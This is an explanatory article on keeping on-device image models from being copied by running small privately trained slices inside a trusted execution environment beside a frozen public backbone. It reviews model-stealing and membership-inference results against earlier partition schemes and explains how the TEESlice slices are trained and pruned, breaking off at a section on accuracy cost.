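# Training a small private model slice on top of a public backbone

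## What is a private model slice, and what is it meant to protect?

A private model slice is a small set of neural-network layers that a company trains on its own data and attaches to a larger public network. The public network runs unprotected on the ordinary processors of a customer's phone or computer. The slice runs only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The rest of the device, including its operating system, should not be able to read the code and data inside the TEE. This setup is meant to let a company ship a model to devices it does not control without giving the devices' owners a working copy.

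*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on mobile AI, uses a skin-cancer screening app as an example. The user photographs a patch of skin, the phone converts the picture into an array of numbers, and a vision model stored on the phone returns a melanoma prediction with a referral to a dermatologist. Suppose the firm selling the app made its model by downloading a public image-recognition network and training it further on clinical photographs that it had paid to collect and label. Running the model on the phone keeps the user's photographs there and lets the app work without a connection. But it also puts the firm's main asset on hardware that belongs to someone else, and a competitor can buy a phone, install the app and search for the model.

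Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that anyone with physical access to a device, or with privileged software on it, can copy the complete model from storage. One study in their review examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. In another, an automated tool reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. The reviewers conclude that current encryption and code obfuscation do not stop this kind of copying.

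### What there is to steal

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. The lists passed between layers are called features. A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W* of stored numbers, called weights, to get *Wx*, and usually adds a constant. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, are linear in the same sense. Non-linear layers sit between the linear ones and mostly apply a fixed rule to each number separately. The most common, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

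The linear layers contain nearly all the weights and perform nearly all the arithmetic. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that non-linear operations make up about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, a widely used image network. The paper describes an early system for splitting a network between a TEE and a faster processor.

Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. Pretraining is the long first round, on a large general collection such as the ImageNet photographs. Many companies and laboratories publish the resulting weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised collection. It saves the firm in the example much data and computing time, because the public network can already pick out edges, textures and shapes.

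Conventional fine-tuning updates weights throughout the network, so what the model learns from the clinical photographs spreads through all its layers. This makes the weights valuable for what they can do and sensitive because they carry traces of the training data. Each of these properties creates a separate threat.

*Model stealing* means building a substitute model that reproduces the protected model's function. An attacker who can read the weights can copy them. Otherwise, the attacker can feed pictures to the app, record its answers and train a substitute on the pairs.

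*Membership inference* means working out whether a given example was in a model's training data. It usually works because a network behaves slightly differently on examples it was trained on, for instance by making more confident predictions. For the skin-cancer app, a successful inference could reveal that someone's photograph was in a clinical collection, and therefore that they had been a patient.

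How well either attack works depends heavily on what the attacker can see. With *white-box* access, the attacker sees the model's internals, including its weights, while *black-box* access reveals only inputs and outputs. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) introduced the private-slice system TEESlice in *No Privacy Left Outside*. They describe white-box stealing as accurate and usually needing a negligible number of queries, whereas black-box stealing usually takes tens of thousands and produces a worse copy. Defences of this kind aim to limit a white-box attacker to black-box access, which would make stealing harder but not impossible.

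TEESlice assumes a still narrower form of access, *label-only output*. The app reports "melanoma" but not the model's 87% confidence. Confidence scores carry far more information per query than labels alone, and membership inference exploits that information. To check that the assumption was realistic, Zhang and colleagues collected the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight common on-device tasks from three app stores and inspected their output. All 24 apps gave only a label. The sample is small but relevant to classifiers; apps that generate text reveal much more with every answer.

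### Why not run the whole model inside the TEE?

The obvious defence is *whole-model shielding*, which puts the entire model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and lets the user see only its answers. Most personal devices have the hardware for this. Intel's SGX sets aside a protected part of a program's memory, called an enclave. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, runs a separate secure system beside the normal one. A TEE can also produce a *remote attestation*, a digital signature over the code it is running, so the firm's server can confirm that the TEE is genuine before releasing the key to the model.

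Running a neural network inside an SGX enclave is slow. Zhang and colleagues put the added delay at up to 50 times, citing Tramèr and Boneh, who rated the throughput of an unprotected graphics processor (GPU) at 50 or more times that of the same network inside SGX. The enclave was slower mainly because it had no GPU, and GPUs are very good at the large matrix multiplications that dominate a neural network. Memory was also limited. The SGX processors of 2018 reserved 128 MB for protected use, while VGG16 needs about 550 MB, so the machine had to keep moving pieces of the model in and out of the protected area. Using several processor threads inside the enclave brought no noticeable gain.

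Later measurements separate these causes. In *TEESlice*, the extended journal version of the work, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) timed five image networks on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card. ResNet18, a fairly small network, handled 7.67 images a second inside SGX, 79.54 on the same processor outside SGX, and 288.56 on the GPU. Compared with running inside SGX, the five networks ran roughly 7 to 12 times faster on the same processor outside it and 27 to 76 times faster on the GPU. The figure of 50 is thus a fair middle value for this hardware, and it compares a TEE with a GPU, not with an ordinary processor. Inside SGX, none of the five networks came near 30 images a second, which Li and colleagues treat as the minimum for real-time use.

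Small devices have a tighter limit. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), the cheapest microcontrollers with a TEE have tens of kilobytes of secure memory, and even a compact network needs orders of magnitude more.

A GPU with its own TEE would remove much of the difficulty. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential-computing mode, but in June 2024 it cost about $30,000, while a consumer RTX 4090, which has no such mode, cost less than $2,000. Newer processor TEEs, such as Intel's TDX, can protect up to a terabyte of memory but don't match the speed of a GPU. In *Amulet*, a rival design for protecting on-device models, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that most of the improved hardware is for cloud servers and does not reach phones and laptops. This had not changed much by August 2026, when *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) still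 dealt with a slow processor TEE beside a fast GPU whose memory the device's owner can observe.

Whole-model shielding reveals only the model's output labels. A scheme that divides the model between a TEE and a GPU cannot reveal less, so Li and colleagues treat whole-model shielding as the upper bound on security. A divided model passes their test if an attacker who can see the exposed part does no better than one facing the fully shielded model.

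### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this setting is the owner of the device, or someone who has taken it over. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the operating system, can read whatever passes through ordinary memory and the GPU, and can download the same public models and datasets as the firm. Earlier work largely left out this access to public models and data, which matters a great deal for schemes that divide a finished model. In the main tests of TEESlice, the attacker even knows which public network the firm started from and how the private slices are built, but not the slices' weights.

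Other limits favour the defender. The attacker may query the model with less than 1% as many examples as the training set contains. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs with 50,000 training images, the limit is fewer than 500 queries. Zhang and colleagues defend this limit as practical and cite earlier papers that share it, but nothing in the TEESlice design enforces it. A phone's owner can leave the app answering queries all night. Mao and colleagues make similar hardware assumptions but allow any number of queries, and Zhang and colleagues ran additional tests with up to 30,000.

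The threat model also assumes that the TEE works. It excludes *side channels*, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing or its pattern of memory use, and physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's voltage or recording its electromagnetic emissions. Li and colleagues argue that physical attacks are powerful but take so much time and skill that the model may not be worth the effort. That is plausible for a skin-cancer app but less so for a model that cost millions to produce. Excluding physical attacks is also awkward here because the device's owner has unlimited physical access to the chip. Side channels are a practical concern too. Tramèr and Boneh noted in 2018 that researchers had recently demonstrated several against SGX, though they expected Intel's updates to fix them eventually.

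The user's own photographs need no protection from the user. The scheme also does not try to stop information from leaking through the labels, because the same information would leak even if the whole model were shielded.

### How a slice fits into a public network

Private slices keep the GPU in use by changing the order of work. For example, a firm might download a public network with four layers and leave all its weights unchanged. This network is the *backbone*. The firm then adds two small private slices and trains only those on the clinical photographs. On the phone, the GPU does the backbone's heavy arithmetic while the TEE runs the slices. The output of Layer 1 goes into the TEE as the input of Slice 1. Layer 4 receives the outputs of both Slice 2 and Layer 3, so what the firm has learned from its own data adjusts the public features. The backbone and slices together form the *hybrid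 model*. The TEE also runs the backbone's non-linear layers, uses random numbers to mask the features it sends to the GPU, and returns only the final label to the user.

Zhang and colleagues call this *partition before training*, because the firm decides which part will be private before training the model on any private data. Earlier schemes used *partition after training*. They fine-tuned the whole network and then chose some layers or weights to shield, which left other weights shaped by private data exposed. With a private slice, an attacker who copies everything outside the TEE gets only weights that were already public.

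The hybrid model might not be accurate enough. The backbone learned from general photographs and is never retrained on pictures of skin, so the slices have to do all the adapting while staying small enough for a slow TEE. The hybrid model is only useful if its accuracy is close to that of the *original model*, the conventionally fine-tuned network that the firm would otherwise have shipped.

It could also fail on security. The exposed weights contain nothing private, but the attacker still has most of the model, knows where the slices attach to it, and can observe the masked traffic between the GPU and the TEE. This could make the model easier to steal than one kept entirely inside the TEE, even if the slices' weights stay secret.

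## Why does dividing a model after training leave it exposed?

Each layer in the downloaded public network has weights *P*. Conventional fine-tuning changes them by some amount *D*, so the finished layer holds *P* + *D*. Every layer has its own *D*, and together the *D*s contain everything the firm paid for.

If the firm now divides the finished model, putting some layers in the TEE and leaving the rest on the GPU, the attacker can read *P* + *D* directly from each exposed layer. The attacker can fill in the shielded layers with their *P*, which is still on the internet, and get a complete model that lacks only those layers' *D*. A few hundred queries to the app can make up much of that difference. When the TEE holds the whole model, the attacker has *P* for every layer but no *D*, and the same queries achieve far less.

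Zhang et al. and Li et al. attribute the weakness of earlier schemes to dividing the model after training. They argue that training mixes private information into all the weights, which makes it hard for any later choice of layers to isolate that information. The papers on DarkneTZ and Magnitude, two such schemes, had reported good protection, but the substitute models in their tests did not start from a pretrained public network.

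### Five ways to choose what to shield

Zhang and colleagues collected 15 papers from 2018 to 2023 on dividing networks between a TEE and a GPU. They set five aside. Three of these, including Slalom, cannot stop model stealing, one needs two TEEs that check each other, and one costs too much accuracy. The other ten papers choose what to shield in five different ways. The team built one system of each kind and configured it as its designers had described:

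- DarkneTZ shields deep layers, the ones nearest the output. In this test it shielded only the final classification layer.
- Serdab shields shallow layers, the ones nearest the input. Here it shielded the first four.
- Magnitude shields the weights with the largest absolute values, here the top 1%, together with the ReLU layers.
- SOTER shields randomly chosen layers, here 20% of them, and multiplies the weights of the others by a number to conceal their values.
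- ShadowNet shields the non-linear layers and sends the convolutional layers to the GPU in disguise, adding random masks to their filters and shuffling the order.

These choices mostly rest on observations about how networks behave. DarkneTZ found that the last layers revealed the most about which examples were in the training data. Magnitude found that adding noise to a few weights badly damages a network. Serdab fits the comparison less well because it was designed to hide users' inputs from an untrusted cloud server, not to protect the model. Its results do show that shielding shallow layers fails to protect a model.

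### How the attack worked

Zhang and colleagues ran the same three-stage attack against every system. The attacker starts with a public network of the same architecture and copies in whatever weights the scheme leaves readable. For ShadowNet, the attacker must first undo the disguise on the weights. The attacker then queries the protected model with a small set of images and trains the network on the model's answers to produce the substitute model. For this last stage, they used existing code from Knockoff Nets, a standard method.

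In the last stage, the attacker uses the substitute for membership inference. The app returns only labels, but the attacker can read full confidence scores from the substitute. If the substitute contains weights from the original model, it may share the original's extra confidence on its training examples. A separate classifier uses these scores to predict whether each image was in the original training set. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time.

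The researchers ran the attack on four photo datasets. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each have ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and UTKFace contains faces labelled with one of four races. The main results in the conference paper cover AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16. The journal version adds the deeper ResNet34 and VGG19, for a total of 20 combinations of network and dataset. Under the 1% limit on queries, the attacker got fewer than 500 labels on CIFAR-100, or about five per class.

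### What the attacker recovered

The table gives Li and colleagues' results. Stealing accuracy is the share of test images that the substitute classifies correctly, and membership accuracy is the share of correct guesses about who was in the training set. The averages give each accuracy as a multiple of the same attack's accuracy against whole-model shielding.

| Protection | Stealing, average of 20 cases | Membership inference, average of 20 cases | Stealing accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Membership accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 |
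|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.57× | 1.37× | 81.63% | 82.75% |
| ShadowNet | 4.56× | 1.36× | 78.51% | 83.73% |
| DarkneTZ | 4.27× | 1.28× | 70.11% | 81.10% |
| SOTER | 4.20× | 1.16× | 79.28% | 76.31% |
| Serdab | 4.10× | 1.32× | 78.01% | 82.92% |
| Magnitude | 3.85× | 1.25× | 74.84% | 67.55% |
| Whole model in TEE | 1.00× | 1.00× | 15.41% | 50.00% |

On average, all five systems performed much closer to no protection against model stealing than to shielding the whole model. TEESlice's hybrid model scored 1.32 in the same test. In the ResNet18 example, even the best of the five let the attacker build a substitute with 70% accuracy from fewer than 500 queries. Serdab and ShadowNet did no better against membership inference in that example than leaving the model unprotected.

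The ratios behind these averages vary widely because they depend on how hard each dataset is for an attacker with no private weights. On UTKFace, which has only four possible answers, that attacker gets 45% to 49% right, so even a perfect theft can only about double the score. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the same attacker gets 10.9% right, and copying the unprotected model multiplies this by 8.5. Membership ratios cannot exceed 2 because guessing is right half the time, so a ratio of 1.37 is a bigger leak than it looks and means the attacker is right a little over 68% of the time.

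DarkneTZ's result is probably the easiest to explain. With 100 classes, the final layer of ResNet18 has about 51,000 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. The attacker already has all the layers that turn a photograph into useful features for the task, and only has to learn how to sort those features into classes. Five labelled photographs per class are enough to learn much of that sorting.

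ShadowNet failed for a different reason. It places all the convolutional weights on the GPU, outside the TEE, and relies on added masks and shuffled filters to make them useless to an attacker. But the masks vary much more widely than real weights, so an attacker can identify and remove them. The unmasked filters still resemble their counterparts in the public network, which reveals their original order. Zhang and colleagues recovered about 95% of the hidden weights this way.

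Two further measures in the conference paper's appendix show what a stolen copy is good for. With DarkneTZ protecting ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the substitute gave the same answer as the original, right or wrong, on 75.72% of test images. The figure under whole-model shielding was 15.49%. The researchers also used the substitute to make adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to cause a mistake. These fooled the original 99.68% of the time, compared with 25.98% under whole-model shielding. So an attacker can use the copy to find ways of tricking the real app, as well as to compete with it. (The appendix lists identical figures for Serdab on both measures in all 20 cases, which looks like a copying error.)

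The models used in the membership tests had almost memorised their training data. ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 classified 99.99% of its training images correctly but only 61.69% of new ones. A gap that large makes it easy to tell which images were in the training set. A firm that took more care to prevent memorisation would probably leak less through its exposed layers, but this would not stop an attacker from copying those layers.

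There were also exceptions on stealing. With ResNet34, Magnitude was practically as good as shielding the whole model on two datasets. It held the attacker's accuracy to 14.31% on CIFAR-10, against 12.07% for whole-model shielding, and to 45.87% on UTKFace, against 46.16%. Li and colleagues write that even the lowest attack accuracy was much higher than this baseline, which is true of the averages but not of these two cases. A firm could not have relied on similar results elsewhere, since the same 1% setting let the attacker reach 82.66% on CIFAR-10 with VGG19.

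### Would shielding more of the model fix it?

The obvious repair is to move more of the model into the slow TEE, but no more than safety requires. Zhang and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Let *C* be a configuration, meaning a particular choice of what to shield. *R*(*C*) is the security risk, measured by the success of an attack, and *U*(*C*) is the cost. The best configuration *C*\* is then

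*C*\* = arg min *U*(*C*), subject to |*R*(*C*) − *R*(whole model)| < Δ

The firm looks for the configuration that shields the smallest share of computation while keeping risk within a small tolerance Δ of whole-model shielding. This share is the arithmetic done inside the TEE as a percentage of the model's total. It is a reasonable stand-in for delay, because inference took longer as the share rose when the researchers timed three of the schemes inside Intel's SGX.

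They then repeated the attacks over a range of configurations. For deep shielding, they shielded more layers one block at a time starting from the output, and for shallow shielding, starting from the input. For Magnitude and SOTER, they raised the shielded fraction in steps from none to all. They left out ShadowNet, which has no such setting.

Keeping a model safe from stealing usually meant protecting all of it. In the journal version, this was true for 55 of the 80 combinations of scheme, network and dataset. The average share needed was 82.18% for large weights, 82.73% for deep layers, 93.50% for shallow layers and 97.02% for randomly chosen layers. At those levels, there is little point in dividing the model. Some of the true minimums may be slightly lower because the tested steps were fairly coarse, with nothing between 90% and 100% of the weights for Magnitude or of the layers for SOTER.

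Membership inference was easier to stop than model stealing. Shielding deep layers stopped it at an average share of 20.97%, which fits the DarkneTZ designers' observation that the last layers reveal the most about membership. But a firm worried about both attacks has to shield enough to stop both. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, shielding randomly chosen layers stopped membership inference at a share of 0.10% but stopped stealing only at 100%.

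The firm also could not have predicted from the dataset how much computation it would need to shield. To protect AlexNet by shielding deep layers, it would have to shield 100% of the computation on CIFAR-10 but only 39.44% on STL-10, although the two datasets have very similar classes. For Magnitude on ResNet34, the share was 5.22% on UTKFace, 20.35% on CIFAR-10, 94.96% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on STL-10.

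The firm would therefore have to attack its own model to find a safe setting, training a new substitute for each configuration it wanted to check. It would have to repeat this for every new network or dataset. In the skin-cancer example, a new collection of clinical photographs could make last year's setting unsafe. Even then, the firm would rule out only the attacks it thought to try.

### Does every division after training have to fail?

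The benchmark is strong evidence against these five systems as their designers configured them, and against versions of the four adjustable ones that use little protected computation. It does not prove that every division after training must fail, because the tests cover five fairly small image networks and one main method of stealing. The researchers also had a competing system to promote, although they released their code for others to check. Their results include a few divisions that worked with little protected computation, such as Magnitude on ResNet34 with UTKFace.

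The root-cause argument also has a gap, because the traces of private data that fine-tuning leaves in the exposed layers are not necessarily useful to an attacker. In some layers, *D* may hardly change what the layer responds to, which would make *P* + *D* little more useful than *P*, which the attacker already has. A method that could reliably find those layers could leave them exposed.

In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of attack on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100 and found that shielding four deep layers failed, even though those layers held over 85% of the parameters. But they came close to whole-model protection by shielding only about 8% of the weights, which they chose by comparing the finished model with the public model it started from. Disguising the weights has worked less well. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke ArrowCloak, a newer scheme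 of that type, in August 2026.

The order of training and partition therefore mainly affects what the firm has to prove. After a conventional fine-tune, the firm has to show by experiment that the *D* in each exposed layer is useless to an attacker, and a better attack could later overturn that result. If the firm chooses the partition first and trains only the private slices, *D* is zero in every exposed layer, so the firm does not have to run this test on the weights on the GPU.

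## How is the private slice trained and kept small?

Choosing the partition first makes training harder, because only the small private slices can adapt to the new task and the firm does not know in advance where in the network it needs them. In TEESlice, the firm first attaches more slices than the TEE could run and trains them together. It then removes the least useful ones a few at a time, checking accuracy as it goes. The firm does all of this on its own computers, before any phone receives the model.

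### Adding small layers to a frozen network

The first stage comes from *NetTailor* (Morgado and Vasconcelos, 2019), a method unrelated to security. Its motivating example is a robot that needs many image classifiers, such as one to tell whether a door is open and another to read facial expressions. Fine-tuning would give every task its own full-sized network, however easy the task, and the robot would have to load new weights each time it switched tasks. NetTailor instead keeps one pretrained network and adds a few small layers, called proxy layers, for each task. TEESlice uses proxy layers as its private slices.

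A simpler way to reuse a frozen network is to train only a new final layer, which sorts the existing features into new classes, but this often works badly. On five image datasets, Morgado and Vasconcelos report an average accuracy of 63.05% for this approach and 84.47% for NetTailor. The gap was widest on a dataset of car models, at 52.80% against 90.56%. Telling similar cars apart takes features that a general network doesn't already provide, and telling a melanoma from a harmless mole probably does too.

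The backbone in these experiments is usually a ResNet, a chain of blocks that each contain two or three convolutional layers. Zhang and colleagues call each block a layer of the backbone. Normally a block's output simply becomes the next block's input. NetTailor adds up to three side paths, which start one, two and three blocks back and join at the block's output:

output = α₀·*G*(*x*₁) + α₁·*A*₁(*x*₁) + α₂·*A*₂(*x*₂) + α₃·*A*₃(*x*₃)

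Here *G* is the frozen block, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the outputs of the blocks one, two and three steps back, and each *A* is a proxy layer. The α values are importance scalars that set how much each path contributes.

Training adjusts the α values indirectly, through an unrestricted number *a* for each path. A path's α is *e*ᵃ divided by the sum of *e*ᵃ over all the paths that join at that point. This formula, called a softmax, makes the α values positive and makes them add up to 1, so one path can gain influence only if another loses it. Morgado and Vasconcelos start *a* at 2 for the frozen block and at −2 for each proxy layer. With three proxy layers, the frozen block begins with about 94.8% of the total and each proxy with about 1.7%. Training therefore starts very close to the public network, and they found that this reduced overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples.

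### The loss function

Training means lowering a number called the loss, which measures how far the network is from what its designer wants. NetTailor's loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*cls + γ₁·*E*[*C*] + γ₂·Ω

*L*cls is the classification error. It is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label.

*E*[*C*] is the expected complexity. For every block and proxy layer, it multiplies the arithmetic needed by an estimate of the chance that the finished network will still use that component. That chance is lower when the component's own α is small, or when the α values are small on the paths that feed it or use its output, since a component with no input or an unused output can be removed.

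Ω adds up the squared differences between the new network's features and a teacher's features at every block. The teacher is an ordinary copy of the network that the developer has already fine-tuned on the same task. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the second and third parts, and in the standard setting they are 0.3 and 10.

Without the teacher, the adapted network never matched ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of about 8,000 flower photographs, however many blocks it kept. On 100,000 house-number images, the teacher made little difference. Morgado and Vasconcelos conclude that the side paths overfit when data are scarce. A collection of clinical photographs is likely to be closer in size to the flower dataset.

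With the teacher, NetTailor nearly matched fine-tuning. On a ResNet34, it reached 96.53% accuracy on house numbers, against 96.59% for the fine-tuned network, and 95.51% on flowers, against 95.84%. For house numbers, it also removed nine of the 18 pretrained blocks because proxy layers could replace them. Each task added about 1.9 million new weights, compared with 21.29 million in the pretrained blocks.

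### What TEESlice took and what it changed

Zhang and colleagues kept NetTailor's frozen backbone, small layers, importance scalars and loss that penalises both errors and complexity. Zhang's released code, *TEESlice artifact*, stores the method in a folder named "nettailor". The backbone was a ResNet18 in all the main image experiments, even when the original model was an AlexNet or a VGG16, but a firm could pick another public network. Zhang and colleagues describe ResNet18 as NetTailor's default, though Morgado and Vasconcelos ran most of their experiments on ResNet34.

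TEESlice's changes to NetTailor follow from where the computation runs. On the robot, all arithmetic is equally demanding, so NetTailor's complexity term penalizes a frozen block about 20 times as much as a proxy layer. This pushes training to replace blocks with proxies. On the phone, the slices are the demanding part because they run in the TEE, so NetTailor's penalties would push training the wrong way.

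Li and colleagues describe their loss only in words and do not say whether they changed these penalties. They did change the pruning, which removes parts from a trained network. NetTailor drops weak proxy layers with a fixed threshold and concentrates its repeated pruning on the frozen blocks. TEESlice leaves the frozen blocks in place and repeatedly prunes the slices. Li and colleagues say they made this change because NetTailor generates too many slices for a TEE. They also added protection for the data that pass between the TEE and the GPU, which NetTailor did not need.

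Their description does not mention a teacher either. A firm that wanted one could not always use its original model, because Ω compares the two networks block by block. The blocks of a VGG16 do not match those of a ResNet18, so a firm whose original model is a VGG16 would also have to fine-tune a ResNet18 to use as the teacher.

### Stage one: training too many slices

TEESlice first builds a dense hybrid model by placing a slice between every two backbone layers that are one or two positions apart. A chain of eight layers has seven pairs one apart and six pairs two apart, so it gets 13 slices, compared with 28 if every possible pair were joined.

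NetTailor's experiments suggest that leaving out the long paths does little harm. On the flower photographs, one side path per block gave 96.05% accuracy, while connecting all the blocks gave 95.58%. On the harder datasets, pruning removed most of the long paths. Long paths did help shrink the network for house numbers, where simple features from early blocks are almost enough to recognise a digit.

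The features passing through an image network form a stack of grids called channels, one for each filter. If the grids are larger than those at the slice's destination, the slice first shrinks them to that size by keeping the largest number in each small patch. It then applies a 1-by-1 convolution, which computes each new channel at each position as a weighted sum of the old channels at that position. Finally, batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard range.

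The 1-by-1 convolution processes each position separately, so it cannot learn to detect a new shape by itself and can only recombine features the backbone has already detected. In the skin-cancer app, a slice might learn to give more weight to places where a ragged edge and a dark patch occur together, but the backbone has to detect the edge.

This limit also makes the slice small. Zhang and colleagues state that a slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies, a figure that comes from counting weights. In a block with *c* input channels and *c* output channels, a 3-by-3 filter needs nine weights for each input channel, and a layer needs one filter for each output channel, so the layer has 9*c*² weights. A standard ResNet block has two such layers, or 18*c*² weights, while a 1-by-1 convolution has only *c*². With 64 channels, the block has 73,728 weights and the slice has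 4,096. Morgado and Vasconcelos make the same comparison and give the same ratio for the amount of arithmetic, since the network uses each weight once at every position.

The ratio of block size to slice size depends on the type of backbone. Where a ResNet18 block doubles the number of channels from *c* to 2*c*, its two convolutions have 54*c*² weights and the slice across it has 2*c*², 27 times fewer. A single 1-by-1 convolution would save little in the larger ResNet50. Each ResNet50 block reduces 4*w* channels to *w*, applies a 3-by-3 convolution and expands the result back to 4*w*, using 17*w*² weights in all, while a 1-by-1 convolution on 4*w* channels would need 16*w*². Morgado and Vasconcelos therefore used two 1-by-1 convolutions with a narrow layer between them for ResNet50.

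Even small slices, at two per layer, would do about one ninth as much arithmetic as the backbone. Li and colleagues assume a TEE is about 30 times slower than a GPU. At that ratio, running the slices alone in the TEE would take more than three times as long as running the whole backbone on the GPU.

This stage trains the slices, their scalars and a new final classifier together, while the backbone stays frozen. Each training step still runs the whole backbone forwards and passes error signals back through it to reach the early slices, so freezing the backbone saves less computing time than the small number of trainable weights might suggest.

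### Stage two: removing slices

The second stage turns the dense hybrid into a sparse one. Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure as a short algorithm:

1. Remove every slice with an α below 0.05, the threshold that NetTailor uses.
2. Measure the accuracy of the model that remains.
3. If the accuracy is higher than (1 − 0.01) times the original model's accuracy, save a copy of the model and then remove the *n* slices with the smallest α. Otherwise, remove nothing.
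4. Retrain the model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the last saved copy.

The tolerance of 1% is relative. If the original model is 90.0% accurate, the hybrid has to score above 89.1%.

The following run uses invented numbers. The dense hybrid starts with 13 slices, three with scalars below 0.05. The firm removes two slices at a time (*n* = 2).

| Round | Slices at start of round | Accuracy | Above 89.1%? | What the firm does |
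|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.2% | Yes | Saves the model, removes 2 slices, retrains |
| 2 | 8 | 89.7% | Yes | Saves the model, removes 2 slices, retrains |
| 3 | 6 | 88.6% | No | Removes nothing, retrains |
| 4 | 6 | 89.3% | Yes | Saves the model, removes 2 slices, retrains |
| 5 | 4 | 87.8% | No | Removes nothing, retrains |

The firm ships the six-slice model that it saved in round 4. In round 3, the same six slices were not accurate enough because they had not yet adapted to the removal of two others. The firm then skipped pruning for one round, which gave them time to adapt. The firm saves each model before removing anything from it, so it never loses a model that had passed because of a bad removal.

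The search may not find the smallest possible set of slices. It never puts a slice back, and in this run it never tested a set of five. Removing one slice at a time would test more sizes but take more rounds. If no round passes, the algorithm has no saved model to return, and the firm would have to train for longer, start with more slices or accept lower accuracy.

The importance scalar α is also a rough guide to how much a slice matters. The next layer receives α multiplied by the slice's output, so a slice with a small α can still matter if its output is large. Retraining helps because it changes the scalars, and the next round ranks the slices again.

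The algorithm counts all slices equally, which is reasonable for arithmetic but not for memory. As features move through a ResNet18, the number of channels grows from 64 to 512, and each time the channels double, the height and width of the grids halve. A 1-by-1 convolution therefore takes the same amount of arithmetic at every stage. But a slice on 64 channels has 4,096 weights, while a slice on 512 channels has 262,144, 64 times as many. A firm whose TEE is short of memory rather than speed might do better to rank slices by α per weight.

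Not all the published models meet the 1% rule. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the original model scored 79.94% and the hybrid 76.79%, though the rule requires more than 79.14%. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have measured accuracy on different images during the search, since the algorithm does not specify which images to use. A firm should use images not used in training for the search, then report the final accuracy on a third set. Otherwise the search may favour a model that happened to do well on the images used to choose it.

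For transformers, Li and colleagues use LoRA layers as slices. They rank these layers by the size of their weights because the importance scalars are hard to train in transformers.

### How long the training takes

Zhang and colleagues trained the dense hybrid for half the time needed to train the original model and divided the other half among the pruning rounds, so the two stages together took as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

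That comparison omits the time needed to train the original model. The firm will never ship the original, but has to train it because the pruning rule uses its accuracy. This brings the total in this example to 20 hours. The firm can still predict this total, unlike the time it would spend on repeated test attacks to find a safe way of dividing a finished model.

### Why the search can ignore security

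TEESlice's search solves a similar optimisation problem to the one for dividing a finished model, but with a condition on accuracy in place of the one on safety:

*C*\* = arg min *U*(*C*), subject to *ACC*(*C*) > 0.99 × *ACC*(original)

*C* is now a choice of which slices to keep, *U*(*C*) is the computation they need inside the TEE, and *ACC* is accuracy. The security condition is no longer needed because every slice runs inside the TEE, whether the firm keeps four or thirteen, and the GPU holds the same public weights in each case. Removing a slice makes the model faster and perhaps less accurate, but it does not expose any private weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the search settings, such as *n* and the number of rounds, affect computation but not leakage, and do not need to be tested against attacks.

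Li and colleagues require that training never use private data to change the weights on the GPU. The argument holds only if this requirement covers every stored number outside the TEE, including some that programmers do not usually think of as weights.

The final classifier is new for each task and is trained on private data, so it belongs in the TEE, as do the importance scalars. In NetTailor, the frozen block also has a trained scalar, α₀. If TEESlice keeps this scalar, the TEE has to do the multiplication, because writing α₀ into the block's weights on the GPU would expose a number learned from private data.

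Batch normalisation is easier to get wrong. The backbone contains its own normalisation layers, and for each channel they compute

*y* = γ·(*x* − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

In this formula, γ and β are ordinary weights, unrelated to the constants in the loss, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The mean μ and the variance σ² are running averages computed from the data that have passed through the layer. Training software updates them whenever it processes a batch of images in training mode, even if the programmer has frozen all the weights. A user of PyTorch, the software used to build TEESlice, described this problem in the forum thread *How to freeze BN layers while training the rest of network*. The advice was to switch only the normalisation layers to evaluation mode, which keeps the averages fixed.

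If the firm missed this step, the backbone would end up containing information from the clinical photographs. Training would change two averages for each of a ResNet18's 4,800 normalised channels, or 9,600 in total. These averages describe the collection as a whole and would probably reveal little about any one patient. But they would give an attacker a backbone already rescaled for pictures of skin, which could be a better starting point for a substitute model than the public download. At inference time, batch normalisation is a fixed multiplication and addition, so developers often merge it into the preceding convolution. On the phone, that convolution runs on the GPU, where the attacker can read it.

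Neither version of the TEESlice paper mentions these averages when describing the design. Zhang's guide to the released code lists the folders for training, attacks and the SGX prototype, but does not mention how training treats the averages. NetTailor keeps its pretrained blocks unchanged so that several tasks can share them, which would also require fixed averages, but this does not prove that the TEESlice code keeps them fixed.

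A firm can settle the question for its own model without running any attack. It compares every number it will store outside the TEE with the public file it downloaded, and they should match exactly. If it has merged or rounded any weights, it first applies the same conversion to the public file. The conversion must not depend on private data, so the firm should not choose its rounding scale by running clinical photographs through the network. The public file must also be free of private data, so it cannot be a network the firm trained on an earlier batch of patients.

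The firm's private data determine which slices survive pruning, so the finished model's layout reveals a little information about the data. The comparison cannot detect this leak. The main attacks on TEESlice account for it by giving the attacker the layout from the start.

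## How much accuracy does the separation cost?

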